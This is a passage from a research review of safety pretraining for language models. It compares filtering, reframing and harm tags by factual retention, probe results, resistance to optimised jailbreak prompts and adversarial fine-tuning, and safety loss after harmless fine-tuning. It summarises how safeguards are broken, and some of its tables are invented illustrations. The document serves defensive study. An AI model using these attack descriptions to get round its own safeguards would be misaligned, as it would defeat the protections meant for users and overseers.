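| Start of the interventions | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% of pretraining | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

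The model trained with interventions from the beginning answered twice as many of TriviaQA's general knowledge questions correctly as the model trained only on safe text, but its average across all seven benchmarks was only 1.1 points higher. TriviaQA accounts for about one of those points, so the other six benchmarks hardly changed on balance. At face value, this fits the case for reframing, because the filtered model learned fewer facts.

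Maini and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their model trained only on safe text scored 34.6% on TriviaQA, and adding the rewritten text lowered this to 33.0%. With refusals and moral education as well, the score was 33.3%, and with raw data it was 35.2%. The other group's model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%, though the two models should be almost the same because they share a design and a data recipe. A gap that large probably comes from how the groups ran the test.

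Sam and colleagues gave no worked examples in the prompt for TriviaQA, which requires a short free-text answer. A small base model may have learned the answer and still fail to produce it in the right form. Rewritten conversations and refusal dialogues contain many questions followed by answers, so training on them could have taught the model this form without adding facts. If Maini and colleagues' prompts included worked examples, that would explain both the higher scores and the missing benefit. Anyone with the models could check this by rerunning the test with a few examples in the prompt.

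Even a reliable gain on TriviaQA would be weak evidence about reframing, because general benchmarks don't concentrate on the rewritten subjects. The same problem affects MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 school and university subjects, which Shao and colleagues used to check whether detoxification had damaged their models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, MMLU accuracy stayed between 31.2% and 32.8% while the ability to detect toxicity rose steadily. Since MMLU didn't reflect that gain even when forum abuse made up a quarter of the training data, it is unlikely to show what a model loses when the abuse is deleted.

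Maini and colleagues write that training on safe text alone risks a significant loss of factual coverage. Their benchmark averages show no such loss, at 42.7% for safe text and 42.8% for raw data. Either deleting unsafe text removes less knowledge than they feared, or the benchmarks can't detect the loss. Longpre and colleagues' results favour the second explanation for the ability to recognise harm, but the question is open for facts about harmful subjects.

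### Probes and harm tags

Sam and colleagues also tested recognition with linear probes. For each model, they trained a probe on the activations at the last position of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts and measured its AUC on other texts. Without harm tags in the training data, starting the interventions earlier made the two classes slightly easier to separate. With tags, the improvement was larger, and the classes were easiest to separate in the model trained with tags from the beginning.

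The slight improvement is more relevant to reframed text, although those models had also trained on refusal dialogues. The larger improvement is harder to interpret because a model trained with tags learns to predict a tag inside harmful passages, and its final layer feeds directly into next-token prediction. A probe on that layer may partly measure how strongly the model predicts a tag. Sam and colleagues found similar trends in the first and middle layers, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

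A second difficulty is that the probe's "unsafe" texts were labelled with the same rubric used to place the tags. That rubric mixes topic with attitude, so a probe could do well by separating texts by subject. A model could pass this test and still be unable to distinguish a history of lynching from a defence of it.

### Knowing that, knowing how and recognising

A better test has to start by separating different things that "knowledge of harm" can mean. Romance fraud, in which a criminal pretends to love someone in order to get money, makes a convenient example:

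| Ability | Example | Expected effect of reframing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that | Stating that fraudsters often build trust for weeks before they ask for money | Should survive |
| Knowing how | Writing a series of messages that would persuade a lonely person to pay | May weaken |
| Recognising | Noticing the pattern when a "surgeon working abroad" asks a new online friend for gift cards | Should survive or improve |

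Knowing about a harm overlaps with knowing how to cause it, since a detailed enough description of a fraud is also a guide to committing it. The two still need separate scores. Maini and colleagues turned instructions for illegal acts into refusals, so a test that counted practical skill as retained knowledge would penalise their method for doing what they intended. For some subjects, such as biological weapons, practical knowledge is the main danger and the intervention is meant to remove it.

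In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining data durably removed unwanted scientific knowledge, but it seemed to offer no such protection against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. This is probably because a model can assemble an insult from ordinary language but can't easily reconstruct a laboratory method it has never read. The case for reframing is therefore strongest where deletion would remove facts that people need for harmless purposes.

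### Facts that only the reframed documents contain

A test of factual knowledge should use facts that the filtered model had no chance to learn. Maini and colleagues' rewritten data set, SafeWeb, is public, so an experimenter could write questions from the original versions of its documents and keep only those whose answers appear nowhere else in the training data. The raw-data, filtered and reframed models would each answer these questions, with a few worked examples in the prompt so that differences in answer format don't affect the results.

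The share of the lost knowledge that reframing preserves is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{reframed}} - A_{\text{filtered}}}{A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\text{filtered}}}$$

where A is each model's accuracy. If the raw-data model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the filtered model 20% and the reframed model 50%, R is 30/40, or 75%. The formula is useful only if the raw-data model clearly beats the filtered one. Otherwise the denominator is close to zero, and a difference of one or two questions could change R dramatically.

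R could be low because the rewriting model dropped the fact, as it did with the city and the year in the opening of the Duluth example, or because the fact survived the rewriting but the new model didn't learn it. To tell which, the experimenter could give the rewritten document to a strong model and ask it the question. If the strong model can't answer, the rewriting model dropped the fact, and a better rewriting prompt might help.

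The rewriting model can also add facts of its own, so a reframed model could appear to have retained knowledge that was never in the source. Drawing every question from the original documents reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the rewriting model may restore from memory a fact it would otherwise have omitted.

Small models learn rare facts badly, so many such questions would be too hard even for the raw-data model. The experimenter could instead use invented events, for example by writing 50 hostile web posts about a fictional riot, with consistent names and dates. One model's training data would include the raw posts and another's would include rewritten versions, while the filtered model would get neither. The experimenter would fully control how often each fact appears, though invented posts are less varied than real ones.

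### Recognising harm in new wording

Recognition tests should use texts whose wording is a poor clue to whether they are harmful, including hostile texts in polite language and harmless texts full of alarming words, such as a survivor's account of an attack. Human readers should label the texts by whether they promote harm, since labels from the training rubric would favour models that had learned the rubric.

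The test should also include some kinds of harm that the rewritten documents don't cover. Shao and colleagues did something similar when they tested for toxicity towards people with disabilities, a category missing from the text they had detoxified. If a reframed model recognises only the kinds of abuse explained in its training data, it has learned those examples but not a general ability to recognise harm.

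Each model should be tested with both a direct question and a probe. A probe can find information that the model never uses in its answers, and a small base model can fail a yes-or-no question because it doesn't follow instructions well. If the probe finds the information but the model fails the question, the model may only need instruction tuning. If both tests fail, the information is probably missing or hard to reach.

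### Understanding why something is harmful

Maini and colleagues go further and claim that their interventions made the model better at understanding why a request is unsafe. Their evidence is a lower attack success rate, which a model could also achieve by refusing to discuss whole subjects.

Asking for an explanation is a better test, but a model can easily pass it by repeating one it has seen. The Duluth rewrite's explanation is racism and a lack of respect for people who are different. A model could give that answer to almost any question about prejudice, and a lenient judge would accept it.

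A model gains less from repetition when cases come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact. Suppose someone asks for a colleague's home address to send flowers after an operation. In the other version, the colleague has moved to get away from the person asking. A model that understands the harm should treat the two requests differently and mention the move as the reason. The tester would award a point only if both the judgement and the reason changed correctly. Other pairs should change an irrelevant detail, such as the colleague's profession, to catch models that react to any difference.

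For a stance intervention, these pairs are more informative than another set of facts. A neutral encyclopedia could teach a model when a massacre took place and who carried it out. Reframed text is distinctive because it explains what makes the material harmful, so a model trained on it should do better on these pairs than the control model trained on polite rewrites without criticism.

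## Judging by resistance to deliberate elicitation

A model that can explain romance fraud and recognise it in a message has much of what it needs to write the fraudulent messages itself. Its default output shows whether it does so when nobody is trying to make it. A determined person can reword the request, search for a prompt that works or train the model further. The outcome then depends on the best attack they can manage, so a low rate of harmful text in ordinary use is weak evidence of how the model will respond to them. On this view, developers should state how much effort a safeguard ought to withstand and judge it by the worst result anyone finds within that limit.

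Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a standard test of this kind for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. They ran nine attacks on 21 models and searched 40 configurations of each attack for the most damaging one. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to answers that comply and are more specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences against tampering. The ordinary version reached 0.88, and one defended version reached 0.87.

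An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the search for the most harmful answers cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged may comply with every request but be of little use to a criminal. A defence can also seem to work because it has damaged the model. TAR, for example, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Resistance scores are hard to interpret without a capability score beside them.

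The worst result found is also only a lower limit on the worst result possible. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of defences against tampering, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other research groups attack them. So a claim of resistance is much more convincing from someone who wanted to break the safeguard.

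### Eliciting knowledge and eliciting endorsement

An attacker may want a model's knowledge or its endorsement. In the earlier Black Death example, an attacker who wants knowledge succeeds if the model supplies correct facts about the well-poisoning accusation and its spread. An attacker who wants endorsement succeeds if the model writes a leaflet making the accusation against a minority today, even if every historical detail in it is wrong.

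Common scores combine a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers. After tampering, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models in TamperBench had higher harmfulness scores than the base models, especially at the smallest size. Refusal rates were similar, so the difference seems to come from better answers, not greater willingness. A study of stance should report willingness and quality separately, because an intervention could change one without changing the other.

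These are the results to expect from the three comparison models:

| Model | Knowledge under attack | Endorsement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Supplies the facts | Adopts the hostile voice |
| Filtered | Lacks the facts until someone supplies them | May adopt the voice, which needs few facts |
| Reframed | Supplies the facts | Uncertain |

A reframed model can't reasonably be expected to resist attempts to elicit knowledge, because its developers kept that knowledge on purpose. If reframing preserved 75% of the facts that filtering would have removed, a persistent questioner should be able to get most of them, and a developer who counts this as failure should have deleted the text instead. The one exception is practical instructions. The Safety Pretraining recipe turned the worst material into refusals, so its models might know that a harm exists but lack the details needed to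 cause it.

Endorsement is the fairer test, and there are reasons to expect either result. A model trained on reframed text has mostly seen harmful subjects discussed critically, so an attacker may have to overcome a stronger tendency to criticize them than in a model that never saw those subjects. But hostile text is easy to compose from ordinary language. A model that can explain why a slogan is racist can probably write the slogan, and a small amount of fine-tuning might be enough to make it do that instead.

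Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence against a common argument for reframing, that a model has to understand harmful material in order to refuse it. They removed medical text from pretraining data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The models that hadn't seen the medical text learned this better than a model trained on everything. But a stance intervention aims for a model that can discuss a subject without endorsing a view, which is harder than refusing the whole subject, and the result doesn't show that a model can learn to do that without knowing the subject.

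### Optimised adversarial prompts

The mildest of the deliberate attacks leaves the weights alone and searches for a prompt that makes the model comply. Li and colleagues, who added 4chan posts to clean web text, ran the automated search GCG on 200 harmful requests. They attacked their clean model and the model trained on 10% forum posts, with and without strong activation steering:

| Model | No steering | Strong steering |
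|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 80% | 46% |
| 10% forum posts | 82% | 38.5% |

Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often on both models, so the second model's greater knowledge of toxicity didn't make it harder to attack. The apparent benefit depends on steering, which anyone who runs the weights privately can switch off.

Even with steering, the benefit is uncertain. The attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests against the clean model and 77 of 200 against the model trained on forum posts. This gap of 7.5 percentage points could be due to chance, although a request-by-request comparison would give a more precise answer. Strong steering also damaged the model trained on forum posts more, so a fairer comparison would use steering strengths that damage both models equally. The 10% model with medium steering had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering, but Li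 and colleagues report no attack results for medium steering.

Closer evidence on reframed text comes from Sam and colleagues, who optimised adversarial prompts separately for each of their models. With ordinary sampling, when the interventions started did not noticeably affect the attack's success. One of the four settings was the model trained only on safe text, so the interventions together seem to have added little resistance compared with filtering.

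That result is a good argument for testing models under attack. The model trained only on safe text did worst on harmful openings, but most of its disadvantage disappeared when the researchers used optimised prompts.

With SafeBeam decoding, timing did matter. Models whose interventions started after 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted the attack significantly better than the model with interventions from the beginning and the model with none. In the tests without optimised prompts, SafeBeam had usually worked best with interventions from the beginning, so a developer who chose the starting point from those tests would have chosen a more vulnerable model. The SafeBeam result is a worst case only if the search for prompts took SafeBeam into account, because an attacker who knew about the decoding method might do better.

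### Fine-tuning a model that never learned the facts

Someone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough test of this attack on filtered models. It removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a midtraining stage with more instructional and specialised text.

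The filter first searched for technical terms on a list. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of them, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a trained classifier checked the flagged midtraining documents and restored the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts wrote as a relatively harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and the model with the milder filter about 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also used a second version, in which the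 model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and lasted more than ten times as long as the post-training defences they were compared with. Earlier attempts to elicit this kind of knowledge from comparable models had run for at most 3,000 steps.

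An attack on the models' internal activations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model rated each answer alone. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology. A researcher who used only one question format could therefore have overestimated or missed the effect.

The main weakness of filtering is that someone can supply the missing information in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model, write 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still use facts they read in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented much of this. No model withstood a combination of fine-tuning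 and supplied information.

This weakness may matter less than it seems because, as the researchers note, a person who can already find the right document gains little from a model that reads it back. But the same test would be informative for a stance intervention. Filtering gives a model no reason to decline once it has the facts, whereas a reframed model might decline if its critical attitude extends to documents in the prompt. An experimenter could check by giving both models the facts and asking for propaganda based on them.

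### Rewritten documents and the Safety Pretraining models

*Deep Ignorance* also tested rewritten documents. Deleting information had made models harder to attack, so the researchers reasoned that adding false information might make them harder still. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers in two ways and mixed the results into midtraining. One version changed technical details but would look plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the contents so thoroughly with school-level cell biology that the result was partly nonsense.

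The false documents slightly slowed the models' recovery of knowledge on multiple-choice questions during fine-tuning. They didn't help on the other tests and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suggest that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better. They also suspect that documents rewritten one at a time contradicted each other, so the models never formed a consistent false belief.

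These rewrites changed the facts but not the attitude, so they aren't a stance intervention. But if incorrect text about a subject can bring a model closer to the right answers, accurate text with critical commentary probably will too. For subjects where practical knowledge is the main danger, a model trained on reframed text is therefore likely to be easier to retrain than one that never read about the subject.

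An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* comes closer to endorsement. The researchers took two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered, and tested whether attacks could make them comply with harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 requests based on whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

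| Attack | Result for the filtered model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, 1,218 steps | Only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered model |
| Prompt-based attack without an optimised string | Substantially more vulnerable than the unfiltered model |

Both models were fairly resistant to the optimised prompts and to attacks on their activations. Circuit breaking helped, but fine-tuning on harmful answers rewritten to be compliant but incompetent mostly didn't.

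The filtered biology models withstood an attack of 10,000 steps, but filtering gave the Safety Pretraining model little protection against a much shorter one. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the models differ in size and the attacks had different targets. The contrast still fits the distinction between knowledge and endorsement.

The researchers didn't test a model trained on reframed text, although Maini and colleagues had made one. It would have been the most useful addition to the experiment. If it had resisted fine-tuning better than the filtered model, that would be direct evidence that reframing text in a critical voice protects a model in a way that filtering it out doesn't. Without such a result, the claim that reframing makes endorsement harder to elicit has no direct support.

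### Resistance as a curve over effort

"Resistant to 10,000 steps" and "broken in 64 steps" are both points on a curve. If an attack a costs c(a) and leads to a harmfulness score s(a), the worst result within a budget e is

$$H(e) = \max_{a:\; c(a)\le e} s(a)$$

where the maximum covers only attacks that leave the model reasonably capable. H can't fall as the budget grows, because a richer attacker can still use the cheap attacks. A tester can report H at a fixed budget, or the smallest budget at which H reaches a chosen threshold. Either number alone can mislead.

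Hossain and colleagues tested two defences against a weaker attack and a full-strength one. The weaker attack used at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. Booster, a defence they had tuned against that attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster gave almost no protection against the full-strength attack, where every combination of model and defence in this comparison still scored at least 0.82.

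Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, fixed the outcome and measured the effort. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data and, in one version, added suppression, which means that after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

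| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Removing individual medical words | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times longer, but its 2.09 million tokens equal only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Suppression's lead over the other methods also depends on when the tester stops. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and measured performance on medical questions, the model with suppression stayed ahead of the one with document filtering, but by the end it was level with the one whose pretraining had left out individual medical words.

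Document filtering lasted for only 0.10 million tokens here, compared with about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size, medicine is a much broader subject, and the measures are different. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer expert questions. Estimates of relative robustness also vary. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, but the closest comparison in Glarou and Jaggi's table gives a factor of about 1.5.

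Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest filtered model, meaning that it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. This measures how little the model knew before any attack. It does not measure resistance, and an attacker would not necessarily need 7,000 times more effort to teach the model.

The unit of effort also matters, because an intervention that takes many training steps to overcome may still take little money or expertise to overcome. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps isn't much, since anyone able to run 100 can cheaply run more. It expects data to be the bottleneck, because WMDP's data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create. That bottleneck wouldn't stop someone from eliciting a hostile voice, because abusive text is easy to find.

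For a stance intervention, the most useful curve would show how often a model adopts the hostile voice after increasing amounts of adversarial fine-tuning. Here is an invented result:

| Harmful training examples | Raw data | Filtered | Reframed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| 50 | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| 500 | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The filtered and reframed models would behave almost identically without fine-tuning, and again after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Reframing would show a benefit only between those two points. Given how easily other safeguards against harmful compliance have failed, the most reframing could do is probably to make endorsement harder to elicit, without preventing it. That would help against people who give up early, but it wouldn't make the weights safe to release if the hostile output itself were dangerous.

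Real curves would need repeated runs, several attacks at each budget and a count of outputs in the hostile voice, whether or not their facts are right. The experimenter could also measure how well each model predicts hostile posts that weren't in its training data. This suits a question about voice because the attacker is trying to restore a style, though it would be a poor test of factual knowledge.

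### When users can't change the weights

Many people use models through a company's website or API. They can't fine-tune the weights for 10,000 steps, and the company can screen requests, block answers and close accounts. Judging a hosted model by what someone could do with its weights may therefore seem too strict.

The objection is right about the choice of attack, since the relevant curve for a hosted model is usually over prompts, with the company's other safeguards switched on. But it doesn't make default behaviour the deciding outcome. Optimised prompts succeeded on about 80% of requests against Li and colleagues' small models without steering, and Rathi and Radford note that even systems with classifiers on requests and answers have been broken by prompts found with little effort. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, so part of the stricter test still applies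 to those models.

Tests that require access to a model's weights can be informative even if users never get that access. *Deep Ignorance* argues that if a model resists many kinds of tampering, that is strong evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, so even a successful prompt would elicit little. The developers of a reframed model can't use this argument, because their model still has the knowledge. They have to show that the model is unwilling to misuse it, or that the safeguards around the model will prevent the misuse.

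Hosting also allows an alternative to reframing. Since filtered models can use information in the prompt, a company could delete sensitive facts from the training data, store them in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The database would be less useful for recognising harm than for supplying facts, because a model that fails to detect a veiled threat would have no cue to look anything up.

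## Judging by what survives ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model have ordinary purposes, such as a school training it on arithmetic problems or a shop training it on customer emails, but even harmless training can weaken a model's safety. Maini and colleagues therefore judge a pretraining intervention by the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning, and use this measure by default when comparing the parts of their recipe.

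Safety training makes almost any model look safe when it receives a direct harmful request. Maini and colleagues argue that this training only redirects or suppresses what the model learned in pretraining, so testing the model straight afterwards gives "a false sense of safety". Later fine-tuning on an unrelated subject wears away the suppression, and the model's behaviour then depends more on its pretraining. If two models had the same post-training and were then fine-tuned on the same school mathematics, but only one became much less safe, the difference should come from pretraining.

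### Equal scores before fine-tuning

Two models can give identical answers and still react differently to the same training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no test of a model's answers, however long, can guarantee how the model will behave after one more training step. A toy network that multiplies its input by two weights shows why. Suppose the input is 1 and a training step tries to lower the output. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other weight, here by 0.01 times its value:

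| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 1 | 0 and 9.999 | 0 |

No test of their outputs could distinguish the two networks before the training step, which barely affects one and wipes out the other's output. Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to the last two layers of a larger network. They also trained language models that passed standard safety tests but answered harmful requests after a single training step on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset. They deliberately made these models fragile, so the result shows that hidden fragility is possible, but not that it is common.

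Evidence from more ordinary models comes from Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?* They started from the public SmolLM2 model and tried to pass on the safety of SafeLM, the released Safety Pretraining model, through distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. In one version, the student learned from text that the teacher had written. In another, the student wrote the text and the teacher's predictions corrected it word by word. These are the average attack success rates on four collections of harmful requests, before and after one pass through GSM8K:

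| How the student learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher corrects the student's text | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| SafeLM teacher, teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SafeLM teacher corrects the student's text | 0.16% | 5.16% |

The last two students were almost equally safe before fine-tuning on mathematics but differed by about ten percentage points afterward. A developer who tested them only before fine-tuning would have had no good reason to prefer either. This is the best argument for judging an intervention by what survives ordinary fine-tuning, and it holds even though these students had ordinary pretraining.

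### The ablation ladder

Maini and colleagues gave every model nearly the same instruction tuning and included safety examples so that the model trained on raw data would be a strong competitor. They describe the resulting attack success rates as near zero for all models. But they also write that the raw-data model's rate nearly quadrupled after further fine-tuning. If it ended at 38.8%, it would have started at about 10%, so the models may have differed more before that fine-tuning than "near zero" suggests.

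They then trained the models on GSM8K and repeated the harmful requests. Each row after the second adds one ingredient to the row above it:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
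| Plus harmfulness tags | about 8% | about −12 |

Rewriting alone lowered the rate by 5.2 points compared with the raw-data model, about a sixth of the whole package's headline fall to 8.4%. Compared with the filtered model, it lowered the rate by 10.2 points, which is the better comparison for a developer who has already decided not to train on the raw text.

Maini and colleagues tested refusals only on top of rewriting, and moral education only on top of both, so their results can't show how much each ingredient would contribute alone. If refusals and moral education teach partly the same lesson, whichever came second would seem to add less. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain. The model that included it had the lowest rate among the models without tags, but adding moral education lowered the rate less than either of the other two additions of text.

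The differences of about five points are also less certain than the larger ones. Shang and colleagues weight the four collections equally in their average, although AdvBench has 520 requests and the percentages they report for TDC are consistent with about 50. If Maini and colleagues averaged the same way, the choice of requests alone could produce a gap of about six points between two models. Comparing the models request by request would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't account for variation between pretraining runs. The 5.2-point advantage over raw data is therefore only suggestive, as is the 5.0-point rise behind Maini and colleagues' claim that filtering increases risk.

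### Which decoding method produced the figures

SafeBeam works only if a model has learned the harmfulness tag, so the first five rows can't depend on it. For the last row, Maini and colleagues give 8.4% in the abstract, 8.3% in the introduction and about 8% in the discussion of tags, without naming the decoding method beside any of these figures.

The tagged model was probably tested with SafeBeam, because SafeBeam was responsible for most of the improvement in the base-model test. If so, the last step of the ladder changes both the training data and the decoding method, and the headline result compares a raw-data model under ordinary decoding with a tagged model under SafeBeam. Someone who downloads the weights and uses ordinary decoding should expect a drop closer to the one from 38.8% to 20.0%. That is still a large reduction, and rewriting, refusals and moral education produced it together.

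Maini and colleagues tried tags amounting to 3%, 5% and 10% of a harmful passage's length and chose 5% because it gave the lowest attack success rate after fine-tuning. They reported their result using the same measure, so some of the tagged model's advantage may be luck.

Another comparison was between tags in pretraining and tags added only during instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the rates were about 8% and 30%, respectively. But the model tagged only during instruction tuning had an ordinary pretraining, while the other appears to have had the full intervention, including the rewritten data. An untagged model with all the rewritten data reached 20.0%, so tags can't account for the whole difference.

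### An outside test of SafeLM

Shang and colleagues also tested the released SafeLM. After one pass through GSM8K, its average attack success rate rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, while SmolLM2 with the same kind of safety training rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. This is confirmation from another research group that SafeLM keeps its safety through this kind of fine-tuning.

The absolute figures, however, don't match the ladder. The released model was trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education, so it corresponds to the row with 20.0%, not 0.80%. Shang and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token. Sam and colleagues, who closely followed Maini and colleagues' evaluation, sampled from the ten most likely tokens and fine-tuned with twice Shang and colleagues' learning rate. Either difference could expose more harmful answers. The choice of requests matters too. When Shang and colleagues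 tested models fine-tuned on GSM8K with requests from another collection, BeaverTails, the rate for SmolLM2 was 38.4% instead of 14.16%, though the judge was also different. An attack success rate after fine-tuning is therefore useful for ranking models within one experiment, but nearly meaningless as a property of a model.

SmolLM2 is also an imperfect comparison because it is much more capable. It scored 49.55% on MMLU, while SafeLM scored 26.56%, barely better than guessing among four answers. Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may have reduced SafeLM's capability. But Maini and colleagues' raw-data model also scored only 27.4%, so the gap more likely comes from SmolLM2's longer training on different data. A weak model may also seem safer because its harmful answers are too poor to count. The distillation experiment reduces this concern, since the student that SafeLM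 corrected kept SmolLM2's capability and still lost less of its safety than the others.

Shang and colleagues then replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers. SafeLM's rate on the BeaverTails requests was 23.2% with 20% harmful examples and 40.8% with 40%. By then, the distilled student had lost its advantage over ordinary safety training. SafeLM's safety evidently doesn't disappear as soon as the fine-tuning data includes harmful examples, but these results don't show which of its ingredients was responsible.

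### When the interventions start

In Sam and colleagues' timing study, each model trained on 600 billion tokens, with only safe text until the interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of them, or never. The table shows which starting points gave the lowest attack success rates:

| When they tested the model | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
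| After one pass through GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the best starting point may also depend on when the model is tested. The paper describes the last row in different ways. The abstract recommends starting after 20% to 60% and reports the clearest benefit after fine-tuning, the main text favours about 20%, and the chart caption favours 0% or 20%. A start at 60% therefore looks less attractive by this criterion than in the earlier tests.

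Sam and colleagues suggest a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has learned general language and facts. For SafeBeam, they suggest an early start gives the model more practice connecting the tag with harmful text. Both ideas are plausible, but an earlier start also means more intervention data. If the mixture stays the same after the start, the interventions cover 600 billion tokens for the earliest start, 480 billion for the next and 240 billion for the latest.

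Their observation that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of intervention rules out the simplest alternative, that more is always better. It doesn't rule out a best amount in the middle, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. Every model that received the interventions was still receiving them when pretraining ended, just before instruction tuning. No model received them early and then went back to safe text alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting late from the effect of finishing recently.

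*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that received either web text or safety text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. The safety collection had only 219 million tokens, so the main version repeated it. A control for quantity, run with three random seeds, used a single pass through the collection and still produced most of the full version's effect on how much safety eroded during later preference training. A timing study could control quantity more strictly by giving every model the same intervention tokens at different points, with safe text making up the rest.

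The same study found that 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails test requests overlapped with its safety data, 185 of them exactly, and removed them from the test. This check is also important for the Safety Pretraining models because their pretraining data includes refusal dialogues. A model trained to decline a particular request during pretraining may still decline it after fine-tuning without having learned anything more general.

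### Other data sets and larger models

Fine-tuning on school mathematics may be an unusually mild test. A model has no reason to refuse arithmetic problems, so learning to answer them doesn't directly contradict its habit of refusing. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) built harmless training sets according to how likely a model was to refuse the examples in them. Training on examples the model was initially more likely to refuse went with higher harm scores on AdvBench after 250 steps, although this result came from one fine-tuning seed. It makes sense that a model would lose more of its caution by learning to answer questions it had tended to refuse. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on questions about overdoses might therefore weaken the model's safety more than a school that fine-tunes it on GSM8K.

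Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens the safety of models much larger than SafeLM. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, though less than training on harmful data did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that training on Dolly, a set of general instructions, clearly increased harmfulness in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The problem safety pretraining is supposed to solve therefore still exists at those sizes.

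Whether safety pretraining solves it there is unknown. I found no replication of the ablation ladder with a larger model, and Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained model to work with. They did use SafeLM to correct two larger students from the Llama family:

| Student | Ordinary safety training | With SafeLM as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.55% → 18.74% | 1.70% → 11.57% |
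| 8 billion parameters | 0.47% → 16.66% | 0.44% → 11.86% |

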